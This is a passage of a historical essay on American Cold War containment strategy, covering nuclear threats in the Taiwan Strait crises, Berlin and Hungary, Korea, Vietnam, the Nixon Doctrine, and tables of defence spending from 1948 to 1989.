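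Chinese guns began shelling Jinmen in September 1954. In January 1955 Chinese forces attacked the Dachen islands farther north, and Eisenhower persuaded the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek to evacuate them. In exchange he promised to defend Jinmen and Mazu. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait* (Kulacki, 2020) describes what followed. In March Dulles spoke in a broadcast of "new and powerful weapons of precision", and Eisenhower and Vice President Richard Nixon also made public threats. Dulles told a senior senator that the weapons he had in mind produced practically no radioactive fallout, but a few weeks later he warned members of Congress that the fallout might kill many thousands of Chinese. In April Zhou offered to negotiate, and the first crisis subsided.

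Chinese and Soviet records suggest that nobody was planning the invasion of Taiwan that American officials concluded they had stopped. That same March, Mao told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that preparing to seize Jinmen and Mazu might take three or four years. He was in no hurry because the tension divided the United States from its allies and might force it to negotiate. He thought that he, not Eisenhower, had the initiative.

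Kulacki concludes that the nuclear threats were neither necessary nor effective. He relies heavily on documents collected by one historian, Shen Zhihua, and is arguing against the first use of nuclear weapons today. The records also contain some evidence for deterrence, since Mao told Khrushchev that China would not attack Taiwan as long as American forces were there. American power therefore limited what Mao attempted, though he was talking about forces in the area, not Dulles's threats.

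China resumed heavy shelling of Jinmen on 23 August 1958. Six days later Eisenhower had the words "atomic strikes if ordered" removed from the instructions to the American commander in Taiwan. The Joint Chiefs told their Pacific commander not to expect to use atomic weapons even if China tried to capture the islands. Some senior officers still argued for using them, but Gerard Smith, Dulles's head of policy planning, warned that the Soviet Union might answer with nuclear attacks on Taiwan and the American fleet. On 7 September Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union.

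Mao and Zhou had told the Soviet foreign minister the day before that they wanted to make the Nationalists withdraw from the islands, not to occupy them. Zhou said Chinese leaders had considered that the United States might use small nuclear weapons, and did not expect Soviet help if it did. China kept shelling but took care to avoid American casualties. The crisis eased after the United States Navy helped the Nationalists resupply Jinmen and showed that a blockade would fail. In Kulacki's account, this conventional support was what persuaded China to stop.

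The islands had little military value. Eisenhower said he was involved only because Chiang had put a large part of his army there, against American advice, and losing the islands would destroy Nationalist morale. He complained that he did not like fighting "on the ground of someone else's choosing", which was what Dulles had promised to avoid. A government that relies on threats may feel obliged to defend places it does not need, because a retreat anywhere might make people doubt its promises elsewhere. Dulles told the Chiefs that nothing seemed worth a world war until one considered the effect of not standing up to each challenge.

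### Hungary and Berlin

In Hungary, by contrast, the United States made no threat. When Hungarians rose against their Communist government in October 1956, Dulles said publicly that the United States did not regard the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. Soviet troops crushed the rising in early November and killed about 2,500 Hungarians. Notes of the Soviet leaders' meetings, released in the 1990s, show that the leaders decided on 30 October to pull back and changed their minds the next day. Khrushchev argued that leaving would encourage the West, and he did not expect a major war.

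Soviet leaders thought they would lose a great deal by not intervening in Hungary, whereas in the simple model a challenger loses nothing by staying at home. If they put the loss of Hungary at 100 and the harm from nuclear punishment at 1,000, they would hold back only if the chance of punishment was above 10 percent, ten times the earlier threshold. The council had already written in paragraph 6 that fear of general war would not stop the Soviet Union from acting against what it saw as a serious threat to its security.

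In Berlin the Soviet Union was trying to change the status quo. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin, and said he would otherwise let East Germany control their routes into it. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the roughly 11,000 Western soldiers there could not have held it for long. Eisenhower refused to leave or to send more troops. In March 1959 he said the United States would not fight a ground war in Europe, but he would not rule out a nuclear one.

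Khrushchev let his deadline pass. He renewed the demand in 1961, after John Kennedy became president, and in August the East German government closed the border and began building the Berlin Wall. Soviet and East German records show that Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, wanted to go further and that Khrushchev, fearing a clash with the West, held him back.

Berlin is the best evidence that massive retaliation was credible. Local forces could not have saved West Berlin, yet the Soviet Union never took it. The garrison mattered despite its weakness, because an attack would have killed American soldiers and made it much harder for a president to back down, which raised the chance of retaliation. The threat could not prevent a small step like the Berlin Wall, since the wall stood on East German ground and shut in the East Germans without touching Western rights in West Berlin.

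### Twenty thousand warheads

The Department of Energy (1993) published the official size of the American stockpile for these years. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* how many of the weapons were non-strategic, meaning weapons for use in battle, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles. The NRDC's totals are somewhat higher than the official ones.

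| | 1953 | 1955 | 1957 | 1959 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads, official total | 1,169 | 2,422 | 5,543 | 12,298 | 22,229 |
| Explosive power, millions of tons of TNT | 73 | 2,880 | 17,546 | 19,055 | 10,948 |
| Non-strategic warheads, NRDC estimate | 436 | 857 | 2,244 | 8,462 | 17,237 |

The number of warheads rose nineteenfold in eight years. Their total explosive power rose even faster once hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile, then fell in 1961 as the government retired some of the largest bombs.

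The extra warheads added little to the basic threat. If nuclear punishment does 1,000 units of harm, doubling the harm to 2,000 lowers the chance of punishment needed to deter a challenger from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. Doubt about whether the United States would strike mattered far more, and that doubt grew with the Soviet arsenal. According to later estimates, the Soviet Union had roughly 100 warheads in 1953 and about 2,500 in 1961, though few of them could reach the United States.

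The battlefield weapons had a clearer purpose, because a president might be readier to use a small weapon against an advancing army than to bomb Moscow. But they were harder to control. In 1953 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held most American nuclear weapons, and by 1961 the armed services did, with many at bases abroad or on ships. In March 1956 Eisenhower approved NSC 5602/1, a policy that the United States would use nuclear weapons in operations "short of general war" as he authorised. The President and the Bomb, a collection of documents on presidential control, points out that Eisenhower added a sentence to allow for authorisation in advance. By the end of the decade he had given a few senior commanders written permission to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies if they could not reach him.

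Advance permission makes retaliation more certain, because an enemy cannot prevent it by killing the president. It also means an officer with poor information might start a nuclear war. Accidents became more likely too. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In one, a single switch prevented an explosion after other safety devices had failed.

The war plans had also become hard to limit. Jones found that in the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, was planning to destroy all of China's military and industrial potential and was impatient with the Joint Chiefs' instruction to keep strikes few and close to the fighting. The first unified nuclear war plan, completed in December 1960, called for attacking the Soviet Union, China and their allies with more than 3,000 weapons. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the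 plan frightened him, since after relying on the threat for eight years he had no moderate way of carrying it out.

### The critics and the defenders

The critique of March 1954 had already raised the central objection, that atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly or a vast superiority. It also warned, much as Nitze's committee had, that without local forces a president facing a small attack would have to do nothing or drop the bomb. It closed by counting fifteen references to money in Dulles's speech and replying that even an endless Korean War would be cheaper than an atomic one.

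William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, developed the argument later that year in *The Requirements of Deterrence*. He thought an adversary would judge a threat by the threatening country's record and public opinion as well as its weapons. The United States had accepted a stalemate in Korea without using atomic bombs, so Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that it would use them over something smaller. If they tested the threat and the United States did nothing, they might stop believing its threats even about places that were vital. He wanted punishments in rough proportion to the offence, which would take larger conventional forces.

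Henry Kissinger agreed about the danger of paralysis, but his remedy in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) was for the United States to prepare to fight limited wars with small nuclear weapons, under restraints that both sides understood. This would have been cheaper than raising divisions. But it depended on a losing enemy respecting the limits, and a few years later Kissinger placed more emphasis on conventional forces.

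General Maxwell Taylor, Army chief of staff from 1955 to 1959, argued for more soldiers in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960). He had an interest in making this argument, since the Army had borne most of Eisenhower's manpower cuts. He also relied on nuclear weapons more than the book suggests. In September 1958 he told Dulles that only nuclear weapons could eliminate the Chinese guns opposite Jinmen, and that the United States would certainly have to use them if China began heavy bombing. Taylor might have replied that this supported his case, because Eisenhower's cuts had left him little else to recommend.

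Defenders of massive retaliation point to its results. After July 1953 Eisenhower fought no other war like Korea, and the Soviet Union took no country that the United States had promised to defend. That is a considerable achievement, but eight years is a short test. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 5 percent every year, an appalling risk, the country would still have had about a two-in-three chance of getting through eight years without one.

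The historian Campbell Craig made a subtler defence in *Destroying the Village* (1998). He argued that Eisenhower came to believe that any war with the Soviet Union would become an all-out nuclear war, and refused to plan for a limited one so that his advisers, forced to choose between compromise and catastrophe, would be sure to choose compromise. This fits Eisenhower's behaviour over Hungary and Berlin. It also answers the critics, who thought that a choice between doing nothing and nuclear war would lead to nuclear war, because Eisenhower repeatedly used that choice to avoid fighting.

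It fits Eisenhower's policy towards China much less well. He had approved the use of nuclear weapons short of general war, and in March 1955 he agreed with Dulles that they might be necessary to defend two small islands. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Kulacki quotes, thought the danger of nuclear war was greater in the Taiwan crisis than in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. By 1958 Eisenhower was more careful, partly because he understood the dispute better, and perhaps also because the Soviet Union could now do more damage, as the council had predicted.

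The critics were right that the threat lost value as the Soviet arsenal grew, and that it did little against sieges, shelling and walls. Their fear that it would push a president into nuclear war did not come true under Eisenhower, but he could not pass on his caution with the policy. Kennedy, who had read Taylor's book, made Taylor a White House adviser in 1961 and began paying for the larger conventional forces that flexible response required.

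## Deciding what is vital: Korea, Vietnam and the Nixon Doctrine

Kennedy raised American means to meet commitments he had inherited from Truman and Eisenhower. None of the three presidents seriously tried to reduce American commitments. Doing so requires a government to know what it can give up, and American officials were poor at predicting what they would be willing to give up. The United States went to war for South Korea in 1950 and sent half a million troops to South Vietnam in the 1960s, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had earlier seen little military value in either place.

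### Starting from needs or from threats

A country's vital interests are those it cannot safely lose, and the rest are peripheral, but these definitions do not help officials decide which interests are vital.

One way to decide which places are vital is to ask which would make the country unsafe if an enemy controlled them. Officials can answer this without knowing the enemy's plans, and the list stays fairly short, but it may omit a place that matters for reasons nobody foresaw. The other method is to count whatever the adversary threatens as vital. This picks up new dangers more quickly, but it lets the adversary lengthen the list whenever he likes. Nitze's committee came close to the second method in NSC-68, when it treated a defeat anywhere as a defeat everywhere.

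Kennan came to prefer the first method after he took over the Policy Planning Staff in 1947. A summary published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes his thinking as moving from assessing threats to emphasising interests. He judged which places were vital by their industrial capacity and, according to Heer in *Kennan in the 21st Century*, counted five industrial centres in the world: the United States, Britain, Western Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan.

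In the State Department's *Report by the Policy Planning Staff* of February 1948, Kennan wrote that Americans were "greatly over-extended" in their thinking about what they could accomplish in the Far East. He wanted a careful study of which parts of the region were "absolutely vital to our security", and guessed that the answer would be Japan and the Philippines. He also wanted the government to get out of its "unsound commitments" in China as fast as it could. He expected many Asian peoples to fall under Moscow's influence for a time, and thought preventing this would take far more effort than the American public would ever agree to.

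### Strongpoints and perimeters

Gaddis called the military side of this approach *strongpoint defence*, which means holding selected places and accepting that the adversary may gain ground between them. He contrasted it with *perimeter defence*, which means holding every part of a continuous line and can require far more troops. If an adversary can send ten divisions against any one of twelve places, a government needs 120 divisions to keep an equal force at each, but only 30 if it chooses to defend three. A mobile reserve would reduce both figures, but only if it could arrive before the fighting was over.

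Kennan worked out an Asian version in March 1948, after visiting Japan and the Philippines. Kennan (1948) told Marshall, then secretary of state, that no area on the Asian mainland should count as vital and that American troops should leave Korea as soon as possible. Okinawa would become the main American base in the western Pacific. Bombers there and the navy would stop any enemy from assembling an invasion fleet in a mainland port. Japan and the Philippines would be neutral and have no American bases, provided no other power had bases there.

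A month earlier he had called the same two countries the cornerstones of Pacific security. The two positions are compatible, because it can be vital to keep a place out of enemy hands without needing a garrison there. But the change shows how much depended on his judgement of what an enemy would do. His first practical reason for keeping garrisons small was that Congress could not be relied on to keep funding overseas policies that lacked firm public support.

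Under strongpoint defence, a protected ally may see a neighbour fall and wonder whether it is next, even if the neighbour had little industry. This weakness had already led Kennan to make an exception for Greece.

### Korea: the perimeter and the invasion

In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the United States had "little strategic interest" in keeping its troops and bases in South Korea, because those forces would be a liability in a Far Eastern war. Truman released their memorandum two days before the 1952 presidential election (Truman Library, 1952). Eisenhower, the Republican candidate, had been blaming Truman's secretary of state for inviting the Korean War, though he had been the Army's member of the Joint Chiefs when they gave this advice.

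The last American combat troops left South Korea in June 1949. In *Speech on the Far East*, delivered on 12 January 1950, Secretary of State Acheson (1950) described a "defensive perimeter" that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines. Despite the name, this was a version of strongpoint defence, since it covered a chain of islands and left out the whole mainland. Acheson said the United States would hold the islands, but nobody could guarantee the other areas against military attack. If an attack came, he said, the people attacked would have to resist first and then rely on "the commitments of the entire civilized world" under the United Nations Charter.

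South Korea's absence from the perimeter drew little comment at the time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. After North Korea invaded on 25 June 1950, Republicans said that Acheson had given the attack a green light. *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002) traces the decision to invade through Soviet documents released since 1994, which give this claim little support. North Korean leader Kim Il Sung had been pressing for an invasion since early 1949, and Stalin had refused, mainly because he feared that the United States would intervene. Kim raised the matter again five days after Acheson's speech but did not mention Acheson, possibly because a mistaken newspaper report had made him think South Korea was inside the perimeter. The only released record of Soviet and Chinese leaders discussing the speech concerns China.

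Other historians disagree, relying partly on a former Soviet official who recalled that Stalin had studied the speech closely. A Soviet summary of Kim's visit to Moscow in April 1950 also records Stalin saying that opinion in the United States seemed to be against intervening. He could have reached that view without Acheson's speech, because American troops had left South Korea and the House of Representatives had voted down a small aid bill for the country in January. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in Tokyo, had also publicly described the same defensive line in March 1949.

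Truman's advisers met him for dinner at Blair House on the evening of 25 June. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) shows that nobody argued for abandoning South Korea. Bradley, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the United States had to "draw the line somewhere" and that Korea offered as good an occasion as any, since Russia was not yet ready for war. Admiral Forrest Sherman called Korea a strategic threat to Japan, and Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter compared the situation to the years between the two world wars. But Bradley, Johnson and Army Secretary Frank Pace all either opposed sending large numbers of ground troops or had doubts about it.

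The next evening Truman ordered the air force and navy to support the South Koreans. The State Department's second *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) records Acheson's remark that it was important to do something even if the effort failed. Johnson thought that acting would "save the situation" even if Korea were lost. Bradley warned that if ground forces went to Korea, the United States could not carry out its other commitments without mobilising. Truman said he did not want to go to war. On 30 June, with the South Korean army collapsing, he sent ground troops.

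Korea's ports, factories and position had not changed since the Joint Chiefs dismissed them, but the kind of attack had. Acheson's speech had assumed that subversion was the more likely danger in Asia, and now an army had crossed a border into a state that the United Nations had helped to establish. Truman said in a statement printed in Time that communism had "passed beyond the use of subversion". His advisers also assumed that Stalin had ordered the invasion as a test. On 26 June the CIA (1950) agreed with the Moscow embassy that success in Korea would encourage the Soviet Union to try similar ventures elsewhere in the Far East.

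The historian Ernest May distinguished calculated policies, which balance ends against means, from axiomatic ones, which follow a rule. Gallicchio applies the distinction to American planning in China at the end of the Second World War and finds a similar dilemma in Korea. The defensive perimeter was a calculated policy, but in June 1950 Truman followed the axiom that democracies must resist aggression early, as they had failed to do in the 1930s.

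The first ranking was a sensible answer to the question the Joint Chiefs had been asked, which was whether they would want troops in Korea during a general war. Nobody seems to have asked what the president would do if someone attacked only South Korea. Acheson came closest with his sentence about the United Nations, which Truman's response matched almost exactly. But the ranking was badly wrong as a forecast of American behaviour, and it had already shaped the budget and the withdrawal. Truman had to fight with understrength divisions brought over from Japan.

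Whether Truman was right to fight is harder to say. The Soviet documents show a reluctant Stalin giving in to a persistent ally, which makes the feared series of Soviet attacks look less likely than it did in 1950. They also show that fear of American intervention had held Stalin back for a year, so there was some value in proving that fear justified. Nearly 37,000 Americans died, many of them after Truman decided to go beyond his original aim. On 26 June he had forbidden operations north of the old border at the 38th parallel, adding "not yet". In the autumn he let MacArthur cross it to reunify the country, and China entered the war.

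The Korean War damaged the idea of ranking interests more than it damaged the existing ranking. At the same two meetings Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to protect Taiwan and agreed to speed up aid to the Philippines and to the French in Indochina. In the chapter on grand strategies, Gaddis writes that Americans lost the self-confidence to leave anything undefended. Even Kennan had come to think South Korea's defence vital, but in August 1950 he recommended American retrenchment throughout Asia. *George Kennan's Other Long Telegram* (The Diplomat, 2017) calls his paper much less influential than his cable from Moscow. In the Truman Library copy, he warned that in Indochina the United States was guaranteeing the French in an undertaking that "neither they nor we, nor both of us together, can win".

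### Vietnam: paying for flexible response

Kennedy's strategy of flexible response required what American Foreign Relations calls "flexible options", from limited conventional war up to all-out nuclear war. His government increased the Army's combat-ready divisions from 11 to 16. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's planners aimed to be able to fight "two and a half wars" at once: a Soviet attack in Europe, a Chinese attack in Asia and a smaller emergency elsewhere. Kennedy also expanded special forces training to deal with guerrillas.

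The United States tried this out in South Vietnam. In May 1954 the Joint Chiefs had described Indochina as "devoid of decisive military objectives" and warned that sending more than token forces would be a serious diversion. Eisenhower sent no combat troops but gave the new state in the south about $2 billion in aid. Kennedy raised the number of American military advisers from about 900 to more than 16,000. Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965 and sent large ground forces that summer. The Defense Department's figures show how the war grew and then slowly shrank.

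| Year | American troops in South Vietnam at year's end | American deaths during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 16,300 | 122 |
| 1964 | 23,300 | 216 |
| 1965 | 184,300 | 1,928 |
| 1966 | 385,300 | 6,350 |
| 1967 | 485,600 | 11,363 |
| 1968 | 536,100 | 16,899 |
| 1969 | 475,200 | 11,780 |
| 1970 | 334,600 | 6,173 |
| 1971 | 156,800 | 2,414 |
| 1972 | 24,200 | 759 |

Johnson gave many reasons for fighting in Vietnam, including containing China, stopping wars of national liberation, preserving markets for Japan and showing that America kept its promises. In private the last reason mattered most. In a March 1965 memorandum, John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries, roughly weighted American aims as 70 percent avoiding a humiliating defeat that would harm America's reputation as a guarantor, 20 percent keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent giving the South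 Vietnamese a better and freer life.

The argument behind the 70 percent was that allies and enemies cannot see how firmly a government means its promises, so they judge by what it does. If the United States abandoned South Vietnam, the Soviet Union might expect it to abandon Berlin too, and West Germany might start making other arrangements. A place of no importance in itself then becomes as important as the most valuable place that depends on the same reputation. Anyone who accepts this argument without limits must treat every country to which the government has made a promise as vital.

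George Ball, the under secretary of state, disputed the argument that the United States had to stay in Vietnam to protect its reputation. In July 1965, Johnson asked him whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger if it pulled out. Ball answered that it would be worse for the strongest power in the world to be seen failing to defeat guerrillas. Concern for reputation could therefore be a reason to leave or to stay, depending on whether the war could be won. The European allies whose confidence was supposedly at stake were also less worried than Johnson. No European member of NATO sent combat troops, and President Charles de Gaulle of France had publicly advised the Americans to get out. Asian allies did care, and South Korea sent about 50,000 soldiers, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise move troops from Korea to Vietnam.

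In the Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis attributes Johnson's confidence to a belief that the United States could expand its means as needed and that a seemingly insignificant adversary could not. Johnson told Congress in January 1966 that the country could pay for both the war and his Great Society domestic programmes. He was nearly right about the money. Defence spending rose from $50.6 billion in fiscal year 1965 to $81.9 billion in 1968, but the 1968 figure was only about 9 percent of national output, the same share as in 1961.

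But Johnson put off asking for a general tax increase until 1967, and Congress passed one only in June 1968. By then the federal deficit had reached $25 billion and fewer than 4 percent of workers were unemployed, though Nitze and Keyserling had made their case for expandable means when the economy had idle workers and factories. Consumer prices, which had risen by less than 2 percent in 1965, rose by more than 5 percent in 1969. The Congressional Research Service later put the military cost of the whole war at $111 billion in the prices of the time.

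The other half of Johnson's belief was wrong. North Vietnam had a growing population and two rich sponsors. China sent about 320,000 engineering and anti-aircraft troops between 1965 and 1969, which freed North Vietnamese soldiers to go south. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and other heavy weapons.

Pentagon evidence supports Gaddis's charge that the United States let Hanoi keep the initiative. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, told McNamara that the enemy had started the shooting in more than 90 percent of company-sized firefights. North Vietnamese and guerrilla losses rose and fell with their own decisions to fight or hide. Enthoven thought they could hold those losses to about 2,000 a week however many Americans were there. The American plan was to kill enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them, so extra troops would have raised costs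 without bringing victory. In early 1968, after a large Communist offensive, the American commander wanted 206,000 more troops. Johnson sent only a small part of them and stopped bombing most of the north.

Johnson's strategy was only partly symmetrical, though. He bombed North Vietnam to answer a guerrilla war in another place and with other weapons, which is asymmetrical by Gaddis's definition, and that failed too. He also refused to invade the north or mine its ports, because he remembered how China had entered the Korean War. A government under that kind of constraint will have trouble keeping the initiative whatever its theory of containment, particularly against an enemy who cares far more about the outcome.

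Kennan had advised against this kind of war in his 1948 report, writing that using regular American forces against local Communists was generally "a risky and profitless undertaking". In 1966 he told a congressional committee that he would have been delighted by success in Vietnam if it had taken a reasonable effort, but that the effort had become excessive. He thought a Communist Vietnam might follow its own course instead of taking orders from Moscow or Peking. Vietnam did fight a border war with China in early 1979, but by then it was a Soviet ally, and soon after the war it let the Soviet navy use the base at Cam Ranh Bay. Even Kennan did not recommend leaving at once, but as soon as the United States could do so without "inordinate damage" to its prestige, a condition that could justify staying for years.

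### What Nixon trimmed

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, and in July he told reporters on Guam that Asian countries would have to do more for themselves. He stated the policy formally in November, and it became known as the Nixon Doctrine. The United States would keep all its treaty commitments. It would provide a shield if a nuclear power threatened an ally or another country whose survival it considered vital. In other cases it would supply money and weapons but expect the country under attack to provide most of the soldiers.

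Nixon therefore kept every guarantee. In 1953 Carney had argued that American soldiers abroad were part of the promise, while Dulles saw them as only one way of keeping it, and Nixon agreed with Dulles. By the end of 1972 he had withdrawn almost all American troops from Vietnam. He also withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea, some 20,000 soldiers. The armed forces shrank from about 3.5 million people in June 1968 to 2.25 million in June 1973, and defence spending fell from about 9 percent of national output to less than 6 percent.

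In October 1969 Nixon did cut back the planning goal, from two and a half wars to one and a half. American forces would prepare to meet a major Communist attack in either Europe or Asia, while helping Asian allies against threats that did not come from China and dealing with a smaller emergency elsewhere. In his first foreign policy report to Congress, in February 1970, Nixon admitted that the government had never built the forces for two and a half wars. So the United States had fallen short of its own standard for most of a decade, and he closed part of the gap by lowering the standard.

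The same report contains the clearest official case for starting from a country's own needs: "Our interests must shape our commitments, rather than the other way around." Truman and Johnson had more or less done the reverse. They fought for places that mattered because the United States had promised to help them or because an enemy had attacked them.

### Removing an adversary

Nixon thought he could safely plan for only one large war because the Soviet Union and China were unlikely to attack together. They had been quarrelling openly since the early 1960s, and in March 1969 their soldiers fought on the Ussuri River, which forms part of their border. The Soviet army increased its forces along the border from roughly 15 divisions in the mid-1960s to more than 40 in the early 1970s.

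Nixon changed the planning goal before he approached China. Kissinger, then his national security adviser, flew secretly to Peking in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. The two governments agreed on little except their dislike of Soviet expansion, but that made an American war with China much less likely. Each also gained some leverage over Moscow, which now had to consider that its two main opponents might cooperate.

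This closed part of the gap without trimming, substitution or more money. The forces needed to defend a commitment depend on who might attack it. Taiwan aside, the United States had as many Asian allies after the visit as before, and needed far fewer soldiers to protect them from China. The change even helped in Vietnam. When Nixon mined the harbour at Haiphong in May 1972, which Johnson had thought too dangerous, Peking and Moscow did little more than protest, and the Soviet leaders went ahead with a summit that same month.

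Most of the credit belongs to the Chinese and Soviet leaders, who had fallen out for their own reasons. Kennan had expected something like their split since 1949, and Heer notes that he called it the greatest single measure of containment one could conceive. American officials had years of evidence of the split by 1965, when Johnson justified a war in Vietnam partly as a way to contain China. If they had treated it as real then, they could have reconsidered both the war and the second "major war" in the Pentagon's plans. They had some reason for caution, because Mao was unpredictable, China had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, and both Communist powers were arming Hanoi.

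### The partners who paid

The most common criticism of Nixon from the right was that he saved money and lives at the expense of people who had trusted the United States. Taiwan had the most reason to complain about the opening to China. It lost its seat at the United Nations in October 1971, and in the communiqué that ended his visit to China, Nixon accepted the eventual withdrawal of all American forces from the island. Carter recognised the government in Peking in 1979 and ended the defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. But Congress passed a law providing for continued arms sales, and Taiwan survived and grew rich.

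The peace agreement of January 1973 let well over 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers remain in South Vietnam. To get President Nguyen Van Thieu's consent, Nixon had written to him privately that the United States would "respond with full force" if Hanoi broke the agreement. Congress cut off money for American combat in Indochina from August 1973 and later reduced military aid. South Vietnam fell to the North in April 1975. The new government sent hundreds of thousands of people to prison camps, and some 800,000 people eventually escaped by sea. In Cambodia, where the American-backed government fell the same month, the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people.

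American Foreign Relations notes that historians still disagree about whether Nixon meant to intervene in Vietnam again. In the briefing book for his secret trip in 1971, Kissinger wrote that the United States wanted "a decent interval", which suggests that he could accept a Communist victory if it came late enough. About 21,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war from 1969 onwards, and critics on the left ask what those years achieved if the end was going to be the same. Nixon's defenders reply that the South Vietnamese army beat back a major invasion in 1972 with American air support, and might have done so again.

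The damage to American credibility that Johnson had feared mostly did not occur. NATO held together, Japan remained an ally and nobody attacked Berlin. The United States did lose ground closer to Vietnam, where Laos also came under Communist rule and Thailand asked the remaining American forces to leave. Some writers think the defeat encouraged Soviet intervention in Angola and later Afghanistan, though local opportunities explain those moves at least as well.

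Relying on partners also carried risk. Nixon let the shah of Iran buy almost any non-nuclear weapon he wanted so that Iran could guard the Persian Gulf in place of American forces. The 1979 revolution made Iran an enemy armed with American fighter aircraft.

Nixon gave South Korea a clearer idea of what American support to expect than he gave South Vietnam, and the difference probably mattered. He told President Park Chung Hee about the withdrawal of one American division roughly a year before it was complete. Park was furious, and secretly started a nuclear weapons programme that the Americans later made him abandon. But another American division stayed, the defence treaty remained in force, and the United States promised $1.5 billion to modernise the South Korean army. In South Vietnam, President Thieu kept planning for a war in which American bombers would return, relying on a secret letter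 that Congress had never approved.

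## Did strategy really alternate, and why?

Nixon's defence cuts fit a pattern that Gaddis thought he saw in the Cold War. In *Strategies of Containment* he argued that American strategy shifted from Kennan's asymmetrical containment to the symmetrical kind in NSC-68, then back to asymmetrical under Eisenhower, symmetrical under Kennedy and Johnson, and asymmetrical again under Nixon. He thought the shifts depended on whether officials believed the country's means could grow.

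Defence budgets can test part of this explanation. If beliefs about means drove the swings, spending should have risen when people who thought means could expand took office and fallen when they left, whether or not there was a war. Budgets are a weaker test of the choice of response, because they show much less about how a government intended to use its forces.

### Defence spending from 1948 to 1989

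| Fiscal year | Defence as share of output | Spending in 2000 prices, billions of dollars | What had just happened or was about to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3.6% | 87 | Kennan's strategy begins |
| 1950 | 4.9% | 130 | NSC-68; Korean War about to start |
| 1953 | 13.8% | 416 | Korean War about to end |
| 1956 | 9.7% | 298 | New Look cuts complete |
| 1957 | 9.8% | 304 | Sputnik about to be launched |
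| 1959 | 9.7% | 298 | Two years of alarm over Soviet missiles |
| 1961 | 9.1% | 302 | Kennedy takes office |
| 1965 | 7.1% | 292 | Large ground force about to go to Vietnam |
| 1968 | 9.1% | 420 | Vietnam War near its height |
| 1977 | 4.8% | 251 | Carter takes office |
| 1979 | 4.5% | 257 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan about to start |
| 1981 | 5.0% | 282 | Reagan takes office |
| 1986 | 6.0% | 381 | Reagan's build-up at its largest share |
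| 1989 | 5.5% | 399 | Reagan leaves office |

The shares come from the Economic Report of the President's *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt* (2021). The 1948 share and all the figures in 2000 prices come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Composition of Outlays*, which uses slightly different estimates of output. The 1948 figure is the least certain because an older count of military spending that year is about a fifth higher. FRASER's *Introduction to the Historical Tables* explains that the fiscal year ran from July to June until 1976. Fiscal 1950 therefore ended five days after North Korea invaded the South.

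The largest change in defense spending by far came between 1950 and 1953, and its timing fits the Korean War better than a change in doctrine. Truman had NSC-68 for more than two months before the invasion without acting on it. Eisenhower then cut real spending by 28 percent in three years, though most of that cut would probably have followed the armistice anyway. He stopped at more than twice the 1950 level, so despite believing that means were limited, he kept most of the increase that believers in expandable means had wanted.

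Eisenhower's belief mattered more after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A committee he had appointed, whose report Nitze helped draft, recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. Eisenhower sped up some missile programmes but refused most of the rest, despite great public alarm. Real defence spending was slightly lower in 1959 than in 1957.

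Kennedy held the opposite belief, so spending should have risen when he took office. Real spending rose about 5 percent in fiscal 1962, partly in reaction to Khrushchev's renewed threat to West Berlin. According to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned*, Kennedy built up conventional forces in Europe to have "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action". The crisis helped him get the money, and flexible response influenced how he spent it. But by 1965 real spending was 3 percent below its 1961 level, and defence's share of output had fallen by two percentage points.

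Then Johnson sent the army to Vietnam, and real defence spending rose by 44 percent in three years. But defence averaged 8.3 percent of output from 1962 to 1969, under the strategy that supposedly assumed expandable means, compared with 10.1 percent in the previous eight years, under the strategy that assumed limited means.

Spending fell again as Nixon withdrew from Vietnam. By 1977 it was 14 percent below its 1965 level in real terms, so the end of the war cannot account for the whole decline. Nixon's lower planning goal and a Congress that had turned against military spending may each explain some of the rest.

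The rise in defense spending in the 1980s began before Ronald Reagan took office. Real spending reached its lowest point in 1977 and grew slowly until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. It grew by about 4 percent in fiscal 1980 and 6 percent in 1981, a year Carter had largely budgeted. Under Reagan it grew by 9 percent in 1982 and 8 percent in 1983. No war explains an increase of that size, though the invasion of Afghanistan had made it easier to win votes for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001* puts the peak in 1985 because it counts the money Congress made available each year, which the Pentagon took several more years to spend.

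Wars therefore account for the two largest increases and most of the two largest decreases. Beliefs about means probably mattered in 1957, when Eisenhower resisted a shock, and after 1981, when Reagan took advantage of one.

### Whether doctrine changed what governments did

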